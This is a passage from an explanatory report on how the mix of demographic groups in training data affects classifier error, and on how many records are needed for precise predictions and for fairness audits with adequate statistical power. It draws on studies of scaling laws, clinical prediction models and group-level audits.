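| Copy B's records | 9,000 | 1,000 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Discard 8,000 from A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.4% | 13.6% |

Collecting new records reduces B's error by more than four points and also lowers A's slightly, through the shared term. It does not close the gap, because B would need 36,000 records to match the accuracy A reaches with 9,000.

Copies do not count as additional examples in the law because they contain no new information. Suppose the true error for B is 14%. An estimate from 1,000 independent records has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Using every record nine times leaves the standard error at 1.1 points, while 9,000 independent records would reduce it to 0.4. Tan and colleagues note that over-sampling by duplication also makes a model prone to overfitting the minority. Copying can still change the result in a way the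 law does not describe, by giving B more influence when a rigid model has to compromise between two rules.

Discarding records leaves both groups with more errors, even though it narrows the gap from about 5.3 points to 3.2 and would look like an improvement in an audit that reported only the gap. B has as many records as before, so its first term is unchanged, but its shared term more than doubles because the dataset is a fifth of its former size.

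A balanced dataset can therefore be worse for the minority than an unbalanced one. If the employer kept all 9,000 records from A and collected 2,000 more from B, B would make up only 25% of the data, but its error would be 9.6%, compared with 13.6% with the balanced set of 2,000 records.

#### When discarding helps

The law assumes that extra examples from any group never hurt. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in a collection of skin images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. They measured accuracy on images from the other studies with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Removing the large study raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905. Its images were unlike the test images, so the benefit of removing them outweighed the loss of training data.

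Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported another exception in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. They trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in artificial pictures, where the background (water or land) could be a misleading clue. The four combinations of bird and background formed the groups. When they copied images until the groups were equal in size, accuracy on the worst group was 36.6%, compared with 37.6% for the original data.

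Discarding images appears to have worked much better than copying them. The published figures for equal groups cannot both be right, though, because they put the worst group's accuracy (83.7%) above the average across groups (77.7%). The results for an unequal mix that the researchers calculated do not have this problem. With that mix as the target, accuracy on the worst group was 84.8% after discarding and 54.1% after copying. Having fewer majority examples can help when those examples lead a model to rely on a misleading clue. The scaling law does not account for this, because in it examples from other groups can only help or make no difference.

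### The 2021 experiments

Rolf and colleagues tested the law on five datasets. For each, they fixed the size of the training set and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, repeating every mix ten times. They then varied the size too and fitted the law to the results, with separate exponents for each group.

| Task | Groups | Exponent p | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pictured thing move by air or land? | Animals / vehicles | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
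| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Aged 55 or over / under 55 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0 / 0 |
| How many stars did a reviewer give? | History / fantasy books | 0.074 / 0.020 | 0.41 stars / 0 |
| Did an online student earn a certificate? | Up to secondary education / beyond | 0.14 / 0.068 | 0 / 0 |
| Is income above $50,000? | Women / men | 0.018 / 0.21 | 0 / 16% |

Overall error was high when a group was nearly absent. In the air-or-land task, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures, and in the skin task, when older patients made up less than 20%. Between these extremes, overall error changed little on most datasets, but the error for individual groups sometimes changed considerably. The employer's example shows the same pattern, which means that a developer can often reduce one group's error with little effect on overall error.

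The experiments also compared ordinary training with two methods that give some groups more influence. Reweighting had little effect on the certificate and income tasks and increased the error for book reviews. On the two image tasks, a method that minimises the error of the worst-off group worked better than over-sampling to match the population. Both methods helped most when one group had very few examples, and much less when the mix was already good. They therefore seem useful partly because they compensate for a poor mix, which the researchers found less effective than collecting a suitable one in the first place.

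#### How far to trust the fitted values

The fitted curves followed the general trends, but the individual parameters were uncertain. The law can describe a slow decline with either a very small exponent and no floor or a larger exponent and a high floor. For women in the income data, the fit has an exponent of 0.018 and a floor of zero. With that exponent, halving the first term would take more than 10^16 times as many examples, so the term is practically constant and acts as a floor. When the researchers added features that revealed each person's sex, the exponent for women became 0.14 and the floor 5.5%.

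As with the earlier learning curves, two fits can be nearly identical over the sizes a developer has tried and still give different predictions for larger ones. The simple formulas for the best share also don't hold when the two groups have different exponents, because the best share then depends on the size of the dataset.

#### The pilot study

Rolf and colleagues also tested whether the law could help plan a larger collection, using the book reviews. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy book reviews, trained models on many subsets of the sample and fitted the law. From the fit, they calculated which mix of the two genres in a new dataset of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews should minimise the worse-off group's error. They then drew that dataset, trained a model on it and measured the result. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

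On average, the calculated mix gave the worse-off group a lower error than either equal shares or population shares did, without raising the overall error. But the mix itself varied greatly from one pilot sample to the next:

| Reviews in the new dataset | Lowest recommended share for history | Highest recommended share for history | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 4% | 1% |
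| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% | 82% | 7% |

For the largest dataset, the recommended number of history reviews ranged from less than one to 32,800. That dataset was eight times the size of the pilot sample, so small errors in the fitted curves could grow large when extrapolated. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such estimates as one signal among many, especially when the planned dataset is much larger than the pilot.

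History reviews were the smaller group, at 38% of the population, but in hindsight their best share of the training data was only 1% to 7%. Fantasy ratings were harder to predict, and training on fantasy reviews seems to have helped a good deal in predicting history ratings too. Raising history to an equal share would have moved the data in the wrong direction for reducing the worse-off group's error.

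### Newer ways to estimate a group's needs

Researchers still have no standard method for predicting a group's error from the number of examples and the mix of groups. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) says the form of this relationship is unclear and assumes, for simplicity, that examples from one group do not help another. This would mean setting t_g to zero in the scaling law. The assumption probably makes fairness look more expensive than it is, because data from other groups often help.

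The way people prepare the data is one source of uncertainty. In the study by Ding, the students followed the same protocol with the same random seed but made their own choices about things like missing values, and their fitted exponents still varied by an average of about 14%. In the earlier example, 1,600 records were enough for an error of 10% if p was 0.5. If the other parameters stayed the same, a p 14% lower (0.43) would require about 5,300 records, and a p 14% higher (0.57) would require about 650. In practice, when the fitted exponent changes, the other parameters usually change too and partly offset it within the range of the data.

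Ding also gives the number of examples that each type of model would need to reach an error of 0.15, and marks the target as unreachable if the model's fitted error floor is 0.15 or higher. The same check is useful when planning for groups, because it distinguishes a shortage of data from a problem that more data cannot solve. A target that is unreachable for one type of model may still be reachable for another with a lower floor.

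#### Checking the curve during collection

A developer can track the learning curve as data arrive instead of relying on a forecast. In *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a model that predicts kidney injury in intensive-care patients. They simulated recruitment from a database, rebuilt the model after every 100 patients and checked it on repeated resamples of the data. They stopped adding patients when the model met a preset standard at two checks in a row.

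A conventional formula used before recruitment had given a minimum of 342 patients. This assumed that the model would rank a patient who developed the injury above one who did not 78% of the time, as an earlier study had suggested. The true figure was 67%, and the model needed 1,100 patients to keep its predictions from being too extreme by the chosen standard. Stricter standards for individual predictions required even more. With the true figure, the formula would have given 994, so most of the shortfall came from the wrong assumption.

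Legha and colleagues applied their rule to all patients together, but the employer could draw separate curves for A and B and keep recruiting from whichever group had not yet met the standard. This would avoid extrapolating far beyond the available data, but it would work only if the employer could continue recruiting. A group whose floor was above the standard would never meet it, so the employer would also need a rule for when to give up.

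#### Calculating which group to add

Pan and colleagues calculate which way to change the mix, which avoids the many training runs of a pilot study. They model each group as a cloud of points and calculate how accurate the best linear classifier for a given training mix would be on balanced test data. This requires two main measurements from real data: how easily a model can separate the labels, and how easily it can separate the groups. They then use the derivative of the accuracy to find the change in the mix that would improve average accuracy fastest.

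In one theoretical example, balanced data gave an accuracy of 92.1%, but a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. Some of these were far from balanced, so a developer may be able to use a cheaper mix that works nearly as well if one group is expensive to recruit. In tests on three image datasets and one text dataset, many unequal mixes also did as well as balanced data or better. When the researchers added data step by step, changing the mix in the calculated direction raised accuracy faster than moving towards equal shares. However, they chose starting mixes for which the theory predicted a large difference, so the tests do not show how often the method would beat balancing in general.

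The theory also assumes unlimited data when it describes the best classifier for a given mix of groups, so it cannot be used to determine whether a group needs 1,000 examples or 100,000. It complements a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the amount of data, but cannot replace one.

#### Screening for groups that need their own data

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to fit power laws like that of Rolf and colleagues to their own experiments and found that small changes in the data substantially changed the fits. They attribute this partly to small samples and partly to large differences in how groups responded, with some gaining nothing from a larger share. The exponent is hard to estimate when a group's performance barely changes with its share.

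Alloula and colleagues propose a check that takes less work for developers who adapt an existing model to a new task. Such a model converts each image or text into a list of numbers, and the check measures how much those numbers differ between groups. If people with the same label get nearly the same numbers whichever group they belong to, training on examples from either group should have almost the same effect. The researchers prove that if the developer retrains only the model's last layer and the groups' numbers are close enough, changing the groups' shares of the training data cannot change either group's accuracy much relative to the overall accuracy.

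The check is meant to find groups whose own-data term in the scaling law is small. It could indicate whether the records the employer collects need to come from B at all, but not how many to collect from B.

All these methods assume that the new examples resemble the people the classifier will serve. When Tan and colleagues added up to 1,000 patients from one ethnic group at other hospitals to a training set of 1,000, the number added poorly predicted the change in accuracy for that group. For one hospital, adding all groups' records from any other source improved accuracy for white and Black patients but usually reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". The employer would benefit from buying a few hundred records from another company and checking whether B's error falls before spending its budget on 8,000.

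## How many are needed for precise predictions and for checking the gap?

The scaling law predicts a group's average error, which can be acceptable even when predictions for individual people are unreliable. Developers also need enough test data to tell whether an error gap exists. Yet Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025) report in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility* that most healthcare AI studies give no reason for the size of their datasets.

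### Equal numbers and unequal precision

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a complication occurs in each of two groups. If it observes n patients from a group with a true risk of p, the 95% interval around its estimate extends about this far on either side:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Rearranging gives the number of patients needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

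| True risk | People needed for a margin of 2 points | Margin with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 1.9 points |
| 30% | 2,020 | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 2,400 | 3.1 points |

With equal numbers of people from each group, the estimate has a larger margin of error for the group whose risk is closer to 50%. As a fraction of the risk, however, the margin is larger for the group with the lower risk. To estimate each risk to within a fifth of its value, the hospital would need 865 people from a group with a 10% risk, but only about 225 from a group with a 30% risk.

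### The uncertainty of each person's prediction

A risk model gives different estimates to different people in the same group, and some of these estimates are more certain than others. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, show how to calculate each person's uncertainty before training a logistic regression. Their method has five steps:

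1. List the features that the model will almost certainly use, along with any characteristics, such as ethnicity, that matter for fairness.
2. Find or simulate a dataset that shows how these features occur together in the target population.
3. Assume a model that relates the features to the risk, preferably one from an earlier study.
4. Calculate Fisher's unit information, which measures how much an average person's record helps to estimate the model's weights.
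5. Calculate the uncertainty of each person's prediction at a given sample size, or the sample size needed for a given uncertainty.

The unit information, I, is a matrix:

I = average of p(1 − p) × xᵀx

Here p is a person's risk under the assumed model, and x is a row containing a 1 followed by the person's features. The product xᵀx is a matrix of every pair of entries in x multiplied together. With n people in the training set, the uncertainty for a person with features x is:

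variance of the predicted log-odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Logistic regression adds up its weighted features on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction on this scale, and the developer then converts its ends to probabilities. Because the sample size n appears only once, the developer can calculate I once and then quickly try different values of n.

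People with unusual combinations of features tend to have wider intervals at any sample size. If group membership is the only feature, the formula gives approximately the same margin as the hospital example, where n is the number of people in that group.

#### An example with three features

Riley and colleagues apply the method to a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no features: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. An older formula, which aims for good predictions across the whole population, gives a minimum of 453 people. At that size, the average interval would be eight percentage points wide. For people with all three warning signs, who make up about 2% of patients and have a risk of 49%, the interval would run from 28% to 70%.

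Effective sample size is another way to express this uncertainty. *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk* defines it as risk × (1 − risk) divided by the variance of the predicted risk. For people with all three signs, it is about 20, so the prediction is as precise as an average from 20 similar patients with known outcomes. Only about ten of the 453 patients would have all three signs, so about half of the information behind the prediction comes from the other patients.

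Making every interval ten points wide or less would take 9,126 people, but this may be unnecessary. If doctors offer preventive treatment to anyone with a risk above 6%, a patient whose interval runs from 28% to 70% should get it despite the wide interval. With a 20% threshold, precision would matter more for patients with a risk of 13%, and narrowing their interval to 15 points would take 1,224 people. The required sample size therefore depends on where each group's risks lie relative to the threshold.

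### Comparing precision between groups

Once every person has an interval, the developer can average the widths within each group and calculate the chance of misclassification, which is the chance that sampling error puts a person's estimate on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. The table shows the results for two examples.

| Example and sample size | Group | Share of patients | Average interval width | Average chance of misclassification |
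|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, 795 people | White | 72% | 13 points | 10% |
| Kidney injury, 795 people | Asian | 2% | 35 points | 19% |
| Breast cancer, 920 women | Postmenopausal | 74% | 13 points | 3.0% |
| Breast cancer, 920 women | Premenopausal | 26% | 14 points | 5.9% |

The breast cancer example comes from Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), who extended the method to outcomes that occur over time. The model would predict whether the cancer returns within five years, and doctors might consider chemotherapy if the risk is above 20%. The intervals are almost equally wide in both groups, but misclassification is about twice as likely for premenopausal women. This may be because the assumed model gives them a lower risk, other things being equal, which may put more of them near the threshold. The researchers considered the difference too small to be an important fairness concern.

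The kidney example shows a much larger difference. The model includes ethnicity as a feature, so it must estimate a separate weight for Asian patients, who would number only about 20 of the 795 intensive-care patients. When Riley and colleagues left ethnicity out, the average interval was 17 points wide for both Asian and white patients, even with 511 people in total.

Leaving ethnicity out makes precision similar across groups because the model no longer estimates any weight from one group alone. But the intervals measure only the uncertainty in the weights and assume that the model has the right form. If Asian and white patients with the same features have different risks, a model without ethnicity could give Asian patients precise but wrong estimates.

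When estimates for a group are imprecise, Riley and colleagues suggest recruiting more of that group than its share of the population. The developer should then recalibrate the model so that its average predicted risk matches the population it will serve. Imprecision is a good reason to over-sample a minority, but the right amount depends on how wide the intervals are and need not make the groups equal in size.

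Equal precision is sometimes easy to achieve. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to linear regression and applied it to a model that predicts children's lung capacity from age, height and sex. The older formula gave a minimum of 237 children, while 694 would keep every interval no wider than 0.3 litres. Precision was similar for boys and girls.

#### What the calculation leaves out

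These calculations apply to standard regression models, and more flexible models may need much more data. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower method that works for any type of model. It simulates many training sets of the same size, trains a model on each and measures how the models perform. A developer can then choose a size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of meeting a performance target.

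Incomplete records can raise the required sample size further. In simulations by Martin, Bladon and colleagues (*Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, 2026), models trained on data with missing values sometimes needed twice the usual minimum sample size to perform as well as models trained on complete data. If one group's records have more missing values, the same number of records could provide less information about that group.

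### How many cases does it take to detect a gap?

Suppose a classifier detects a disease in 80% of the people who have it in group A and 75% in group B. Only people with the disease count towards these true positive rates. If the auditor tests m of them from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / m + 0.75 × 0.25 / m) = √(0.3475 / m)

The auditor calls a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% when no gap exists. Power is the chance of getting a significant result when the gap is real. For 80% power, the true gap must be a further 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 2.80 in total:

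0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.3475 / m)

This gives m ≈ 1,090 people with the disease from each group. If 10% of each group has the disease, the auditor must test about 10,900 people per group. Detecting a gap half as large, between 80% and 77.5%, would require almost four times as many.

#### Dividing the test set between groups

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general version of this calculation for groups with different base rates. For a true positive rate (TPR), each group's variance per person tested is:

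σ² = TPR × (1 − TPR) / base rate

The total number of people needed is smallest when each group's share of the test set is proportional to its σ. The next table applies this to the employer's classifier, which would admit 95% of A's completers and 90% of B's. The base rates are 80% for A and 60% for B, and the power is 80%.

| B's share of the test set | People from A | People from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
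| 10% | 4,425 | 492 | 4,917 |
| 50% | 658 | 658 | 1,316 |
| 61% (the best split) | 483 | 767 | 1,250 |

Balancing the test set works well here, cutting the total by almost three-quarters compared with a 10% share. The best split is only slightly better. But if only people from B are hard to recruit, the employer may prefer the first row, which needs the fewest from B. Equal numbers would also work less well if the base rates differed more. With equal true positive rates and base rates of 20% and 2%, the group with the lower base rate should supply about 76% of the test set.

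The number of people needed also depends on the fairness measure. For an income model that Singh and colleagues examined, detecting a gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as detecting a gap in selection rates. Selection rates are also easier to check because the auditor does not need to know anyone's true outcome.

An audit that finds no significant gap does not show that the groups are equal. Singh and colleagues suggest that auditors who want to support a claim of fairness instead assume there is an unacceptable gap unless the data rule it out. By their formula, an auditor needs about 1,000 positive cases per group to show that the gap is below five percentage points when both groups have a true positive rate of 80%.

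Testing whether predicted probabilities are accurate can take even more people. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) calculated that a heart-valve example with an outcome rate of 1.8% would need at least 9,835 people, of whom 177 would have the outcome. A developer who wanted the same precision for each group would need a similar calculation for each.

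### An audit that ran short of data

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit method on simulated patients. They generated cohorts of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups by 15 characteristics, such as race, insurance and age, and by three combinations of characteristics. They wanted about 8,000 test patients per group to detect a five-point gap with 80% power, but none of the 78 groups had that many. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Because the patients were simulated, the results cannot show how large the gaps are in real hospitals.

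If 25% of patients have the disease, a group of 308 includes only 77 positive cases. An audit comparing two such groups would have 80% power to detect a difference in true positive rates only if the rates were about 80% and 60%.

The target of 8,000 is doubtful because the paper's table of power calculations is inconsistent. For groups of 1,000, the table gives a 15% chance of detecting a five-point gap, but also lists 4.6 points as the smallest detectable gap. Under the paper's formula, a detectable gap is one the test has an 80% chance of detecting, so the two figures can't both be right for the same test. The power figures are consistent with counting only positive cases and assuming they make up about a tenth of each group. The figures for the smallest gap seem to be based on everyone in the group, which makes the audit look more sensitive than it is.

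Even the power figures give only 73% power at 8,000 people, and reaching 80% would take about 9,500. But between 17% and 38% of the simulated patients had the disease, depending on the disease. At a base rate of 25%, the earlier formula, applied to rates of 80% and 75%, requires about 4,400 people per group. The median group was far too small by any of these standards.

The results for individual characteristics show why group sizes matter. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positive cases, and Roy and colleagues calculated that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The gap was larger for race than for food security (27 points against 19), but the race gap was significant for 11 diseases, while the food-security gap was significant for all 16. The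 smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group.

### False alarms and the choice of test

Small groups can also make a fair classifier look unfair. If two groups have ten positive cases each and the same true positive rate of 80%, their measured rates will differ by about 14 points on average, so a rule that flags every gap above five points would often raise a false alarm.

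*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends adapting the test to the size of the group. For large groups, the auditor compares the gap with its standard error, as in the calculations above. For small groups, the auditor uses Bayesian inference, which combines the data with a prior assumption about which rates are plausible. Ferrara also defines a "no-power zone", in which a group has too few people for the test to reveal unfairness. The auditor can then report that the data are insufficient rather than that the classifier passed.

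A Bayesian estimate for a small group can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the classifier detects seven of a group's ten positive cases. If the prior treats every true positive rate as equally plausible, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 89%. If the auditor uses a prior worth 40 cases at a rate of 80%, perhaps based on other groups, the interval narrows to between 66% and 88%. Most of that precision comes from assuming that the group resembles the others, which is what the audit is supposed to check.

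Auditing many groups further increases the number of cases needed. With 20 comparisons, a simple correction for chance findings divides the 5% false-alarm limit by 20. Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 75% would then take about 2,080 positive cases per group instead of 1,090. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes an audit of every combination of race, sex and age group among 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data. One measure was the fraction of people labelled high-risk who reoffended. The audit found that this fraction was substantially below average only for three overlapping groups: women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

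A better test can sometimes compensate for a smaller sample. *FairTree* (2026) compares two ways to detect a difference in loss between groups. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the group labels to measure how often chance produces an equally large difference. A fluctuation test checks whether the losses deviate systematically from their average when the cases are sorted by a characteristic. In simulations with 500 cases, the permutation test had low power at every group mix, while the fluctuation test had high power even when the minority made up 20% of the sample. Roy and colleagues used a permutation test, though for a different measure, so another test might have detected more gaps in their data. Neither test can be used for a group that the records do not identify.

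### Estimators for very small groups

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, try to estimate error rates for groups that are too small to analyse separately. Their error rates refer to what would have happened without treatment, because a high risk score can lead doctors to prevent the outcome it predicted. They start from an identity:

group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all positive cases)

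If the overall false negative rate is 20%, and a group accounts for 5% of missed cases but only 2.5% of positive cases, the group's false negative rate is 20% × 5/2.5 = 40%. Calculating the rate this way helps only if the two shares are estimated using data on everyone.

Wastvedt and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome without treatment, whichever group they belong to. This lets them use data from patients in large groups to help estimate how many positive cases a small group has. The assumption fails if the labelling rules differ between groups. In their simulations the method still worked when the assumption was false, but an auditor would struggle to check the assumption in a group with only a few known outcomes.

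The method can also use outside records that contain features and group membership but no outcomes or predictions. These records help estimate how likely a person with given features is to belong to each group, and they get less weight if they don't match the main data well.

Wastvedt and colleagues applied it to a model that helped decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a specialist hospital. They had test data on 3,649 patients and outside records on 8,449 more. The outside records had a weight of only 0.4%, so nearly all the improvement came from sharing information between groups in the test data.

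The new estimates were much more precise for Black patients, even though the data included only 11 missed cases among them. For the roughly 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the older method had given an implausible false negative rate of 100%, with no interval. The new method's estimate was more plausible, but its 95% interval ran from 0% to 100%.

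## What happened when researchers changed the group mix in real data?

Researchers can separate the effect of a group's share from the effect of a larger dataset by keeping the total fixed and replacing examples of one group with examples of another, as Rolf and colleagues did in 2021. Later experiments of this kind have used photographs, X-rays, online comments and speech. Equal shares worked well in some of them, but in others an unequal mix gave a smaller gap between groups, or no mix made much difference.

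### When one group is harder to classify

In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025), Claucich, Hooker and colleagues began with artificial data, where they could control how hard each group was to classify. Each data point represented a man or a woman who was either healthy or diseased. Both groups had the same feature spread and equal numbers of each label. The researchers varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. To make the task harder for women, they reversed between 0% and 50% of the women's labels before training.

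When all the labels were correct, a training set with equal shares of women and men gave the smallest gap and the highest overall accuracy. As label errors increased, the share of women that worked best rose. With 25% of the women's labels reversed, the gap was still 1.3 percentage points smaller with equal shares than with 80% women. With 40% reversed, the gap was 10.6 points smaller with 80% women. In a second test, the labels were correct but followed different rules for women and men, and a training set with 60% women did better than one with equal shares.

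The label errors in this experiment must have affected only the training data. With 40% of the women's training labels reversed, the classifier still classified roughly 75% of women correctly, which would be impossible if 40% of their test labels were wrong too. Extra examples help here because most labels are still correct and the mistakes average out. They would not help if the noise floor were high, meaning that the women's outcomes were unpredictable from the features.

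Claucich and colleagues then adapted an existing image network to two real tasks. One was to detect blond hair in the CelebA photographs. They used 4,350 photographs of each combination of sex and hair colour, so that sex and hair colour were not associated. When the training data had equal shares of men and women, the network was still less accurate for men. Training on 80% men and 20% women narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy.

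The other task was to detect cloudy areas in the lungs on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. With equal shares of men and women, the network was slightly less accurate for women, and the best mix was 40% men and 60% women. In both tasks, the best mix contained more of the group that had lower accuracy at equal shares.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. On real data, Claucich and colleagues had no independent measure of difficulty, so they inferred it from the gap between groups at equal shares. They acknowledge that such a gap could also arise because one group's examples are less varied, and that difficulty may depend on the model. They suggest that a better measure would be how often experts misjudge the same cases. They also found the best mixes by trying several, so a developer with a different dataset would need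 to repeat the search.

#### A formula for unequal noise

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, derive the mix that should equalise accuracy when one group's labels are noisier. In their model, each person has a single feature, and the label is positive if the feature plus a random amount exceeds a threshold. The random amount has a standard deviation of σ_A in group A and σ_B in group B. The expected gap is:

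expected gap = √(2/π) × (σ_A / √n_A − σ_B / √n_B)

This is zero when n_B / n_A = σ_B² / σ_A². If B's standard deviation is twice A's, B needs four times as many records as A, or 8,000 of the employer's 10,000. The scaling law also gave a four-to-one ratio for a group with twice the s² when the exponent was 0.5.

However, the proof measures error as the distance between the learned threshold and the true one, which leaves out the noise floor. Even with a perfect threshold, the classifier would make more mistakes about B because B's labels are more random. The formula therefore shows how to learn both thresholds equally precisely, but that is not enough to equalize the groups' error rates.

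### Why a group's share matters in some cases and not in others

Alloula and colleagues used chest X-rays, skin images and online comments to study how strongly a model's accuracy on a group depends on that group's share of the training data. They divided each dataset into two groups in several ways, such as by sex, age or type of scanner. For each division, they built eleven training sets of the same size, with one group's share running from 0% to 100%. They adapted an existing model to each set, repeated this nine times for every mix, and fitted a straight line relating the accuracy on each group to its share.

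The table shows some of the slopes as the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a group's share rises from 0% to 100%. Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases.

| Task | Groups | All layers retrained | Only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Side or frontal X-ray view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
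| Fluid around the lungs | Women or men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fluid around the lungs | White or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Source of the images | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Men or women | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Random halves | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Toxic comment | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |

For the X-ray task, a model trained only on men was almost as accurate for women as a model trained only on women. For skin lesions, leaving out a source of images lowered accuracy on images from that source by about 13 points. The paper's text reports slopes from 0 to 0.14 (14 points), but the largest in its tables is 12.9 points. When the groups were random halves of the data, their share of the training set should have made no difference, but the slope for skin images was −1.0 points, so slopes of about a point in that dataset mean little.

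#### Three common explanations

Alloula and colleagues tested three common beliefs about which groups benefit most from a larger share of the training data: those that were rare in the model's earlier training data, those on which the model started out least accurate, and those with very unequal numbers of positive and negative labels. None of these beliefs held consistently. Patients with support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, made up 23% of the X-ray data, but increasing their share had little effect on accuracy.

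Three of the nine statistical tests did find a significant relationship. The effect of group share was related to initial accuracy for X-rays and comments, and to label imbalance for comments. These factors may matter in a particular dataset, but a developer could not rely on them in a new one.

#### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose instead that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents the two groups differently, even among people with the same label. They call this the latent separation hypothesis. "Latent" refers to the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts each image or text into. Their screening check for groups that need their own data is based on the same idea.

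The researchers illustrated this with a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Each digit was red or green, which was irrelevant to the answer, and the network represented the two colours similarly. Its representations of low digits (below five) and high digits (five and above) were about twice as far apart. Reducing the share of one colour hardly changed accuracy on that colour, but reducing the share of low or high digits sharply lowered accuracy on those digits. All these groups started out equally common, with equal base rates and accuracy, so none of the three common explanations would have predicted the difference.

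In the real datasets, too, groups that were further apart in the model's representation were generally more sensitive to their share of the training data. This held when the researchers retrained every layer or trained models from scratch, but the correlations then ranged from a weak 0.33 to a strong 0.93. Differences between types of image were usually larger than differences between demographic groups.

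To test whether representing groups differently makes a model more sensitive to the group mix, the researchers trained an X-ray model with a penalty for doing so. The penalty reduced the distance between the groups' representations by about 13%, and the average effect of group share fell from one point to zero. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. A model that has learned less about the disease might be less sensitive to the group mix for that reason alone, so this is only modest evidence of a causal link.

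#### The theorem and its limits

The theoretical result covers models in which the developer retrains only the last layer, so each image keeps the same list of numbers. It uses the total variation distance, which is 0 if two groups' lists have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Let ε be the largest such distance between the groups among people with the same label. For two classifiers trained on different mixes:

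change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by one point, neither group's accuracy can change by more than seven points. The proof uses the fact that, for a given label, a classifier's chance of being right differs by at most ε between either group and everyone with that label. This holds for both classifiers, so when one replaces the other, a group's accuracy can change by at most 2ε (six points here) more than overall accuracy does.

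The theorem guarantees that the mix matters little when the distance is small, but it does not guarantee that the mix matters a lot when the distance is large. The same assumption also means that the gap between the groups under any one classifier cannot exceed ε. A large gap that remains at every mix therefore requires a large ε, so the theorem cannot explain such cases.

Estimating ε is also difficult. Alloula and colleagues measured the distance separately for each number in the list and then averaged the results, but the theorem requires the distance between the complete lists. If two groups differed completely in one number out of 1,000 and matched in the rest, the average distance would be 0.001, but the true distance would be 1. The published bounds could therefore be too low. Small samples can also make them too high. In the skin data, even randomly chosen groups had an estimated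 distance above 0.25, so the bound allowed changes of more than 50 points.

These problems make the measure more useful for ranking groups than for predicting exact changes in accuracy. Alloula and colleagues used it this way with two foundation models, large models that developers adapt to particular tasks, each trained on more than a million images. The measure suggested that the type of X-ray image would matter most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing by view or by scanning procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The reported gain is about three percentage points in the paper's text but two in one figure caption.

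A hospital with a limited budget might therefore benefit more from collecting X-rays taken from different angles than from equalising the numbers of men and women. This conclusion depends on how the hospital defines the groups. Alloula and colleagues caution that a model may be insensitive to the shares of white and non-white patients but sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group within those broad categories.

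### When the records come from several sites

In experiments, researchers can usually pick individual records to get the exact group mix they want, but a developer may have to recruit from hospitals or schools and accept whoever is there. Borza and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets with real locations, including records of 48,612 intensive-care patients. They built training sets of 2,000 records with 200 different group shares, either by picking records at random from each group or by choosing which sites to draw from.

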